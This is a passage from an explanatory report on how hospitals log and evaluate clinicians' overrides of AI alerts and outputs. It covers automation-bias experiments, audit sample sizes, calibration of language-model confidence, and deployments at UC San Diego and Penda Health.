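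Noori and colleagues classed an alert as "handled" if it prompted any interaction and "ignored" if it did not. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe grade of tetanus. The researchers suggest that the clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what the alerts meant, or already aware that the patient was deteriorating. A log with only these two categories cannot distinguish between these explanations.

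Some dismissed alerts later proved correct. For one patient, the clinician confirmed eight alerts as signs of the most severe grade. The clinician dismissed five others or marked them as uncertain, but the patient progressed to that grade within six hours of each. Another 24 alerts came more than six hours from the progression and were counted as false.

All five of those alerts came from one patient, so they cannot show how often clinicians wrongly dismiss alerts. Also, a study clinician outside the care team judged them. The treating staff did not know about the alerts, so no treatment given in response could distort the comparison with what happened next, but the study clinician's judgments are a poor guide to how a nurse responsible for the patient would respond.

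The log also left out cases where a patient got worse while the model predicted a low risk, because the system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%.

### Reasons that explain nothing

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.45 million medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals over 31 months. Doctors overrode 95% of them. The software required doctors to choose from a menu each time, but they chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43.4%. About 81% of the overrides therefore had no informative reason. Doctors typed a comment for 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters, such as "Gjgfh".

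Override reasons that look sensible can also be uninformative. Among 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). This records only what the doctor intended, and a hospital can tell whether the monitoring happened only by linking the override to later tests.

A better menu would separate the causes of disagreement. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose five, which could apply to a deterioration alert as follows:

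- Context: the nurse knows something that is not in the record, such as that the patient is in pain.
- Judgment: the nurse has the same information as the model and disagrees.
- Workflow: the nurse agrees but cannot act yet.
- Protocol: a ward rule or an agreed limit on treatment takes priority.
- Capability: the nurse is unsure how to do what the alert recommends.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors decline to start a heart-failure drug because they lack experience with it. A developer who saw only the overrides might remove correct advice when the doctors needed training. The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, and is still being validated. Singh and colleagues expect to infer the cause from patterns of overrides, because clinicians do not report lack of skill as their reason. A hospital might get more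 honest answers by including "I would like a second opinion" among the reasons clinicians can select.

### Forcing an answer

Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" option and fitting the menu to the type of alert. But forcing doctors to answer has drawbacks. The kidney-disease alert blocked the chart until the doctor accepted it, gave a reason for overriding it or deferred it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred 14.6%. Deferring required no reason, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some doctors deferred to avoid giving one. Some comments were useful, such as "angioedema to ACE!" (angioedema is a dangerous swelling), but one was just "x". In four cases, a doctor appears to have ordered a drug by mistake.

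Whether clinicians must answer each alert should probably depend on the number of alerts. The Saudi hospitals generated about 4,700 a day, and few doctors would answer thoughtfully at that rate. The example hospital has about four a day across all its wards, so a required choice from a short menu is reasonable. The nurse should be able to close the window, go to the patient and answer afterwards.

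### Recording the nurse's own view first

A log that begins with the alert cannot show whether the alert changed anyone's mind. If nurses called the doctor after 30 alerts but were already worried about 24 of those patients, the alerts prompted at most six of the calls.

A radiologist can record a reading of a scan before the software's result appears. This is harder on a ward, because the alert reveals that the risk is high. The hospital could instead ask nurses at the start of a shift to rate their concern about a few randomly chosen patients, and later compare these ratings with the software's scores. Some clinicians may welcome judging first. Those interviewed about the sepsis system wanted to make their own evaluation before following its advice, and had to leave the alert window to do so. But the hospital should never delay an urgent alert to collect a rating.

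### Audit trails, privacy and being watched

Linking the override log to the health record's audit trail can show whether a nurse opened the chart before answering. A bedside examination does not appear in the trail until somebody writes down a finding, so an empty trail does not prove neglect.

The linked log is also a detailed account of how individual staff work. Noori and colleagues recommend restricting access by role, using pseudonyms and storing pointers to the chart instead of copies. Such protections can remove useful evidence. Alsaidan and colleagues did not break down overrides by medical specialty, to keep doctors anonymous, so their figures do not show whether a few departments produced most of the empty reasons. As a compromise, somebody outside the nurses' line management could hold the key to the pseudonyms and use it only when reviewing serious harm.

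Storage limits can bias the log as well. If a hospital keeps only the unusual cases, it loses the routine ones in which staff might gradually stop checking the model. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a model that predicts outcomes a year ahead. A hospital's log will also not include a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

Staff may also change what they record because they know others will read it. Alsaidan and colleagues advise guaranteeing confidentiality, and Noori and colleagues want clinicians to have a strong voice in governing the log. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people try to improve it. If the example hospital told its wards to reduce the 40% override rate among answered alerts, nurses could stop opening the 15 alerts they now reject immediately. The rate would fall to 15 of 60,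 or 25%, but patients would receive the same care. The hospital would discover this only if it also tracked the share of alerts seen, which would drop from 75% to 62.5%.

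## Judging whether overrides show effective oversight

Even an honestly recorded override rate does not show whether clinicians catch a system's errors. Suppose hospitals A and B each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI system, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians at each hospital override 100. Both hospitals have an override rate of 10%, but clinicians overrode 80 of the wrong recommendations at hospital A and only 10 at hospital B.

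| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 20 of 900 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 40 | 180 |

Clinicians at hospital B override right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so their overrides are no better than random ones. Overriding a right answer to a yes-or-no question produces an error, so hospital B ends up with 180 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if nobody had overridden anything.

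*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: people take over when the system fails, people detect its errors, or people and the system together do better than either would alone. Hospital A detects most errors and makes 40 wrong decisions, where the system alone would make 100. To meet the last standard, it must also do better than its clinicians would unaided. If they would have made only 30 wrong decisions, the hospital would be better off without the system.

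### Deciding whether an override was appropriate

Most of the evidence on overrides concerns older medication alerts, which follow fixed rules. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Only five studies looked at whether patients had adverse drug effects.

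Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, show how reviewers arrive at such a figure. Their alerts warned prescribers about drugs that can be unsafe when the kidneys work poorly, and prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Six physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for judging an override in three steps:

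1. Check the trend in the patient's kidney function over the previous six months.
2. Look in the chart for evidence that supports the prescriber's stated reason.
3. Check the medication history, including whether the prescriber had already tried a substitute.

The group revised the criteria until its members agreed on more than 90% of a trial sample of 50 overrides. A researcher then reviewed the charts for 300 overrides, an attending physician reviewed each case again, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers judged 85 of the 289 usable cases appropriate (29.4%), which is the bottom of the range in Poly's review.

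Agreement between the two reviewers was high, with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 30% of overrides appropriate, they would agree by chance on 58% of cases (0.3² + 0.7²). A kappa of 0.93 then means that they agreed on about 97%. The studies in Poly's review that reported a kappa had values of 0.79 to 0.97, and pharmacists did most of the judging.

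High agreement shows that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong or differ between hospitals. Three studies in the review examined drug-interaction alerts in intensive care. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one study, and 82% and 84% appropriate in the other two. The alerts may have differed, but the review found no stated criteria or reviewers for the study with 0%.

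Cho and colleagues also tested whether frequent overriders make worse decisions. The 25 prescribers with the highest override rates rejected 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% in the comparison group. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate, compared with 31.6% of the comparison group's. Chance could easily explain that difference, so override rates would have given a hospital very little help in finding its careless prescribers.

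### From medication rules to AI

Two reviewers can judge a sample of overrides of AI predictions against written criteria and report their agreement, as in reviews of rule-based alerts. The percentages from those reviews do not apply to AI, however. A reviewer can check a rule-based alert against its rule, but a predicted risk of 13% has no such rule, and one patient's outcome cannot prove it right or wrong.

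The share of overrides that turn out to be correct can also be misleading. In the example hospital, three of every four alerts are false, so nurses who rejected alerts at random would be right 75% of the time. A better test compares how often patients deteriorate after rejected alerts and after accepted ones. If 25% deteriorate in both groups, the nurses are not telling true alerts from false ones. If 10% deteriorate after rejected alerts and 40% after accepted ones, the nurses are distinguishing them quite well. Treatment prevents some deteriorations after accepted alerts, so this comparison tends to understate the nurses' skill.

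Reviewers of an AI override therefore have to decide whether the alert was right and whether overriding it was reasonable. The alert for bed 12 was right, but whether the nurse's decision was reasonable depends on what she could have known at 06:09. The hospital should record both answers, because judging by outcome alone penalizes sensible decisions that turn out badly, while ignoring outcomes can hide how often staff dismiss true alerts for sensible-sounding reasons.

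Field data on AI overrides are scarce. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, but only four reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes MedGuard, a machine-learning system that raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Clinicians accepted 56.55% of its recommendations, a higher rate than most rule-based systems achieve. However, some acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record and may not have changed the patient's treatment. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how many of the accepted recommendations were right.

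### Who is right when clinicians and AI disagree

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, compared clinicians' decisions with the correct diagnosis. Three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 images of eardrums. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right on 95 images. Without its help, the professors were right 79% of the time and the junior residents 54%.

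In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Response to the AI | Readings | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 395 (79.2%) | 379 (95.9%) |
| Rejected | 104 (20.8%) | 33 (31.7%) |

Most rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. Junior residents reached the right diagnosis in 16.7% of theirs, professors in 42.3% and senior residents in 46.7%.

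Overall, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses in the second session and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. The AI probably caused at most 13 of those 46 errors. In the other 33, the clinician's first diagnosis already matched the AI's, so Yi and colleagues attribute the change to ordinary inconsistency over three months. But the published counts imply that the clinician was right at first and the AI wrong in only 41 to 46 readings, so clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in roughly three out of ten of the readings where the AI could have misled them.

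This was an experiment, not a deployment log. The clinicians saw still images and could not examine patients, and the researchers left out every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The session with AI always came second, so some of the improvement could be due to learning. An ordinary hospital log would lack the first diagnosis, which was needed to identify the 13 cases.

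Other studies found the opposite pattern, with radiologists usually right when they disagreed with the AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI tool on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found discrepancies between the AI's output and the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and an adjudicating radiologist sided with the report in all but two. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, more experienced radiologists were right more often when they disagreed with the AI (45% of disagreements for consultants, 37% for senior residents and 33% for junior residents).

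The right override rate depends on how accurate the AI is compared with its users. It should be low where the AI is much more accurate and high where it is less accurate, and a hospital cannot tell which applies until someone has checked a sample of cases.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when it is wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook a problem that the system did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

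*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and their 30% error rate over the last 40 mammograms was higher than most hospitals would accept from a real product.

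*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on whether doctors notice when a good AI system fails. In it, 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three.

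The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% mentioned a decline in the system unprompted, and only 37.5% reported one when asked directly about changes. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed stable, but they often abandoned their own answer. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Recording a clinician's own view first therefore helps a hospital measure automation bias but may not prevent it.

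The same figures give some support to monitoring overrides in aggregate. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the override rate was 58%. In the first block the rate was at most about 29%. Someone charting overrides across all 48 participants would have seen the rate at least double, although most of the participants noticed nothing. A real fault would probably be less severe and might not show up in the chart.

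Similar problems occur with language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so training did not fully protect them.

Warnings about particular cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 trained physicians and six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only ChatGPT's recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show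 which part of the warning helped. Ratings by other models will miss errors that all the models share, as in Stanford's test of brain-bleed software.

Clinicians do not always defer to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. They changed their assessment to follow wrong advice in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common. It seemed to make the resulting errors larger, but the study had few such cases to analyze.

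*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,760 double readings of mammograms, in which the first reader was either an AI or a radiologist and the second was always a radiologist. The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones to wrong ones (5%). They corrected about half of the false alarms but only 20 of the 52 missed cancers.

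After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a radiologist did, mainly because the second readers dismissed the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what the first reader was. But the AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

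Oversight can work well. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared several AI products with radiologists who could see the products' results while reading CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The products raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds. The radiologists raised 4 false alarms and missed 12 bleeds, so they must have rejected at least 289 of the products' false alarms and caught at least 33 of the bleeds the products missed. A product's errors are easier to spot when radiologists are far more accurate than the product, as they were here.

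A clinician may classify a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, yet still follow that estimate when managing the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the correct diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A log that compared only diagnostic categories would have counted those cases as successful oversight.

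### Auditing what staff accepted

Clinicians who accept an erroneous output don't log an override, so the override logs omit hospital A's 20 accepted errors and hospital B's 90. Reviewing every override would reveal that most of B's were mistaken, but neither hospital could work out from its overrides how many errors it had missed. To estimate that number, each has to have experts check a random sample of its 900 accepted outputs.

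The number of reviews depends on the error rate among accepted outputs, p, and the margin of error that the hospital will tolerate, m:

n₀ = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/m²

For a limited number of accepted outputs, N, the hospital needs slightly fewer reviews:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

| Hospital | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Margin | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | ±2 points | 170 |
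| A | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | ±1 point | 433 |
| B | 90 of 900 (10%) | ±5 points | 120 |
| B | 90 of 900 (10%) | ±3 points | 270 |

Reviewing a sample of 100 accepted outputs is usually enough to tell a hospital like A from one like B. The sample would contain about 2 errors at A and 10 at B. If 6 or more errors triggered a wider review, hospital A would avoid one about 98% of the time and hospital B would get one about 95% of the time. Showing that errors are very rare takes more reviews. If experts find no errors in a sample of n outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a hospital that wants to show a rate below 1% has to review about 300 outputs and find no errors.

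Hospitals can also use the audit to estimate the share of wrong outputs that staff overrode. Suppose hospital A reviews all its overrides and finds that 80 of the overridden outputs were wrong. It also checks a sample of 100 of its 900 accepted outputs and finds 2 errors, which gives an estimate of 18 errors among all 900. Staff would then have caught 80 of 98 wrong outputs (82%). With 4 errors in the sample, the estimate would be 80 of 116 (69%). Because two more errors in the sample would change the estimate this much, the hospital should report a range.

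Reviewers can find more errors in the same time if they check a larger share of the cases where errors are likely. Suppose staff at hospital B accepted 300 outputs within seconds and 600 more slowly. Reviewers check 100 of the fast acceptances and find 20 errors, then check 60 of the slow ones and find 3. Because they checked one in three fast acceptances and one in ten slow ones, the estimated total is 20 × 3 + 3 × 10, or 90 errors. This method works only if the hospital chooses cases at random within each group and records the sampling rates.

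*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses a similar design to audit the correction of errors by clinical AI systems. It groups cases by system and by an AI judge's rating of the original error's potential harm, then samples each group at a known rate. Human reviewers see only the evidence available at the time of the decision, not the system's identity or the AI judge's ratings. They can write their own correction before they see one drafted by a model. A hospital should also mix accepted and overridden cases and hide which are which, because reviewers may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Reviewers should reach their own answer before they see the AI's, as the automation-bias experiments suggest.

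*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count both the correct decisions that became wrong and the errors the AI helped correct. Where that is impractical, expert review of the outputs alone is still useful. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluates a system used in Kenyan newborn units. In that evaluation, 92% of users found the system useful, and independent experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct and another 15% partly correct. Few deployments have measured how many harmful outputs staff let through, although the Kenyan primary-care study mentioned earlier did.

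When a deterioration model gives no alert, staff can accept that output too. In the example hospital, 20 patients a month deteriorate without an alert. Reviewers can identify these patients from their outcomes, read all 20 charts, and check whether a nurse or doctor had already recognized the danger. This review is the hospital's only direct measure of how well staff compensate for the model's misses.

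### Overrides as training data

Overrides could also help improve the model. In their April 2026 proposal, Singh and colleagues treat each override as an expert's preference for action a′ over the recommended action r for that patient. Developers already train language models in a similar way, using people's choices between two answers. Clinicians know more than most people who rate chatbot answers, and the hospital can later see what happened to the patient.

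The proposal gives more weight to skilled clinicians. In simplified form, the probability that a clinician prefers a′ to r is

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

where R is the true value of an action, κ is the clinician's skill in that area from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a′ is better than r by one unit, β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 would choose a′ 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 would choose it 71% of the time. The model therefore learns more from an override by the more skilled clinician.

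In the full version, R also depends on how the clinic earns its money. A doctor paid for each service may refer a patient to a specialist because referral brings in fees and avoids liability, even if starting the drug at once would be better. The developer would filter out overrides caused by lack of time, because they aren't evidence about the quality of the advice. But the developer has to infer which overrides are due to habit, workload or payment, and may get this wrong.

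The estimate of skill is partly circular. The method treats clinicians as skilled if they choose actions the model currently rates as good, and it then updates those ratings mainly from their choices. If the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the method reinforces it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose checking the result against patients' outcomes, but that check requires the same causal assumptions as any other comparison of treated and untreated patients.

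Acceptances can also be misleading feedback for the model. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking appears to agree with them, so automation bias would reinforce the model's errors. Once the model stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the model may never get feedback showing that the advice was good. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally reintroducing suppressed recommendations to test them against held-out cases.

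The evidence that many overrides are inappropriate is a strong objection to training models on raw overrides. Reviewers judged 204 of the 289 overrides in Cho's study inappropriate, so a model trained on them would have learned the wrong response from about 70% of them. A few people's habits would also have dominated the data, because 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs. Singh and colleagues designed their weights for such problems but have not yet reported whether the weights solve them. Until they do, a hospital should let a developer train only on overrides that independent reviewers have confirmed, along with a sample of accepted outputs reviewed in the same way.

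## Applying the three measures to systems that write text

Suppose the example hospital also starts using a language model to draft discharge summaries. A draft contains no predicted risk to compare with an outcome. There is no single right answer either, because two good summaries of the same stay may have almost no sentences in common. A draft can be partly right, with the correct diagnosis but the wrong drug dose. The vendor may also change the model behind the product.

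The hospital therefore needs a substitute for predicted risk. It can use one of three measures of the model's certainty: stated confidence, token probability, or agreement among repeated answers. Each is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The simplest measure is stated confidence, a rating from 0 to 100 that the model gives when prompted for its confidence in an answer. Another measure is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the token probability is the one it calculated for "B".

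*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on 2,522 US licensing-exam questions. The nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, typically stated a confidence of 90 or more whether they were right or wrong. The AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities.

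GPT-4o had the highest AUROC. Of its answers with a token probability above the best cut-off, 98% were right, compared with 66% of those below it. A hospital that sent the answers below the cut-off to a reviewer would have checked about 28% of all answers and caught about 87% of the errors.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models' stated confidence on 2,000 exam questions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Averaged across models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a hospital should check calibration in the specialties where it uses the model. As with risk scores, a model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not separate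 right answers from wrong ones.

Token probabilities are harder to use with free text because they apply to the wording rather than the meaning. A model may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so each looks uncertain even though they mean the same thing. Some vendors also withhold the probabilities, which is why Bentegeac's study left out the Claude and Gemini models.

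*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 confidence measures on 583 cases in which a model had to write its own diagnosis. The model received each case in stages, from 1% of the patient's information to all of it. No type of measure was reliable throughout. Some forms of stated confidence did better than the alternatives on two datasets but much worse on the third.

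A diagnosis can fit everything known so far and still be wrong. In the paper's example, a model is 98% confident of appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, until the patient mentions watery diarrhea. The paper's method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and checks which ones the patient's information supports, contradicts or leaves out. With one model and one dataset, its AUROC was 0.129 above the average for the other methods. This is promising, but nobody outside the team has yet reported testing it in a working clinic.

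### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, a hospital puts the same question to the model several times and compares the answers. It needs no access to the model's internal calculations, but it does have to group free-text answers by meaning first. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) does this for diagnoses and then calculates the normalized entropy:

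H = −Σ p × ln(p) / ln(m)

where p is the share of answers in a group and m is the number of groups. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly. Suppose ten answers consist of five "heart attack", three "myocardial infarction" and two "gastric reflux". The first two belong together, so the groups have eight and two answers, and H is 0.72. Treating all three as different would give 0.94 and overstate the doubt.

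A model that has learned an outdated dose can repeat it every time, so consistent answers may still be wrong. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 exam questions ten times each. Every model was more consistent than it was accurate, from 73% consistency and 55% accuracy in the weakest to 96% and 87% in the strongest. The more consistent models were generally more accurate too, so low consistency is a useful warning. But treating the strongest model's consistency as its accuracy would suggest that 4% of its answers were wrong, when 13% were.

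Among models with similar medical knowledge, consistency may be a bad sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied a concept across related prompts. With benchmark scores held constant, the more consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

A test's setup can also produce high agreement. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), a system using GPT-5.5 gave the same diagnosis 500 times out of 500 for each of two cases. The researchers held the earlier questioning steps constant and repeated only the final one, so any mistake in the earlier steps would have affected every run.

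The reasons a model gives are not a reliable check either. When Bolla's team removed from the question each concept that a model had cited, the answer changed only 23% of the time. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence for a recommendation, although the model may still have used the concepts whose removal made no difference, since exam cases often contain several clues to the same answer.

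### Sepsis reporting at UC San Diego

US hospitals report whether their care for patients with severe sepsis met an all-or-nothing national standard. Checking one patient's chart against it takes 63 steps. Noori and colleagues describe a three-month deployment at UC San Diego Health in which a language model answered 17 of the questions in this check from patients' records. Using the MedLog format, they logged 3,766 calls to the model for 48 patients. The system asked each question seven times and took the majority answer, so the calls form 538 sets of seven.

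Agreement was the share of matching pairs among all possible pairs of answers in a set. Seven answers make 21 pairs, and if one answer differs from the rest, 15 of the 21 pairs agree (71%). Mean agreement was 95.4%, and all seven answers matched in 83.6% of sets. The remaining sets averaged about 72%, so a typical disagreement was one answer differing from the other six.

| Question | Mean agreement |
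|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
| Where did the patient go after discharge? | 98.9% |
| Had the patient already left the hospital? | 90.0% |
| Did the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Did the patient have an infection? | 86.4% |

Agreement was lowest where the model had to interpret notes. To decide whether a patient had left the hospital, for example, it had to distinguish a discharge from a transfer to another ward or a trip for a procedure.

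Matching answers can still be wrong, so the 95.4% agreement rate does not measure accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require trained reviewers to answer the same questions for a random sample of patients without seeing the model's answers. Reviewing only the sets with a disagreement, about 88 in three months, would take less work but would miss every error that the model repeated in all seven answers.

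Small error rates also add up when every answer must be right. The typical patient had 63 calls covering nine questions. If each majority answer were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all nine would be right for only 63% of patients.

### When the vendor changes the model

A language model can change overnight even if the hospital's patients and notes stay the same. The hospital should therefore log the exact model version, the prompt and the settings with every output. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial report from Kenya by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, names the release of GPT-4o used and cautions that the results are tied to that version.

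A new version of a model can be as accurate as the old one but calibrated differently. In Boie's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both answered 88.6% of questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 0.060 and 0.091. If a hospital sends answers below a certain confidence to a reviewer, it has to set that limit again whenever the model changes.

The most direct check is to rerun a fixed set of test cases. The example hospital could choose 200 past stays and list the facts each summary must contain, such as the diagnosis, allergies, medication changes and follow-up. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 10 summaries and the new one in 20.

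| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 176 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 6 |

Only the 18 cases that one version got right and the other got wrong help to decide between them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 200 cases, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so using the same cases for both makes the test more sensitive. The hospital should also run the old version twice, because some results will change between runs of the same model.

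Fixed cases cannot reveal problems with new kinds of patients or notes, and they lose their value if the vendor trains on them or adjusts the product until it passes. The hospital therefore also needs experts or an automated grader (a second language model that scores the first one's output) to review recent drafts. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping more detailed logs after a major update, which would give reviewers more information when they are most likely to find a new fault.

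### AI Consult at Penda Health

Experts and automated graders also make mistakes, and a deployment in Nairobi provides some of the best evidence on how many. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The Kenyan results described earlier came from its text generator, AI Consult. The current version sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but don't have to change their decision.

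*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool, AI Consult. For the others, it ran hidden in the background, as in a silent trial. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published reductions for the main study period.

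| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Random assignment makes this fairly strong evidence that the tool improved what clinicians wrote. It is weaker evidence about care, because the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. The share of patients who still felt unwell eight days later did not differ significantly (3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

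Penda tracked responses to warnings with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final signal was still red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the warnings were changing little. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda could distinguish this change from a general improvement only because it also recorded signals for clinicians without the tool, who could not see them.

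A clinician can sometimes clear a red signal by rewording the note, so a fall in the rate of red signals does not prove that care has improved. A green signal does not rule out errors either. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended in green for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red.

### Errors by reviewers and graders

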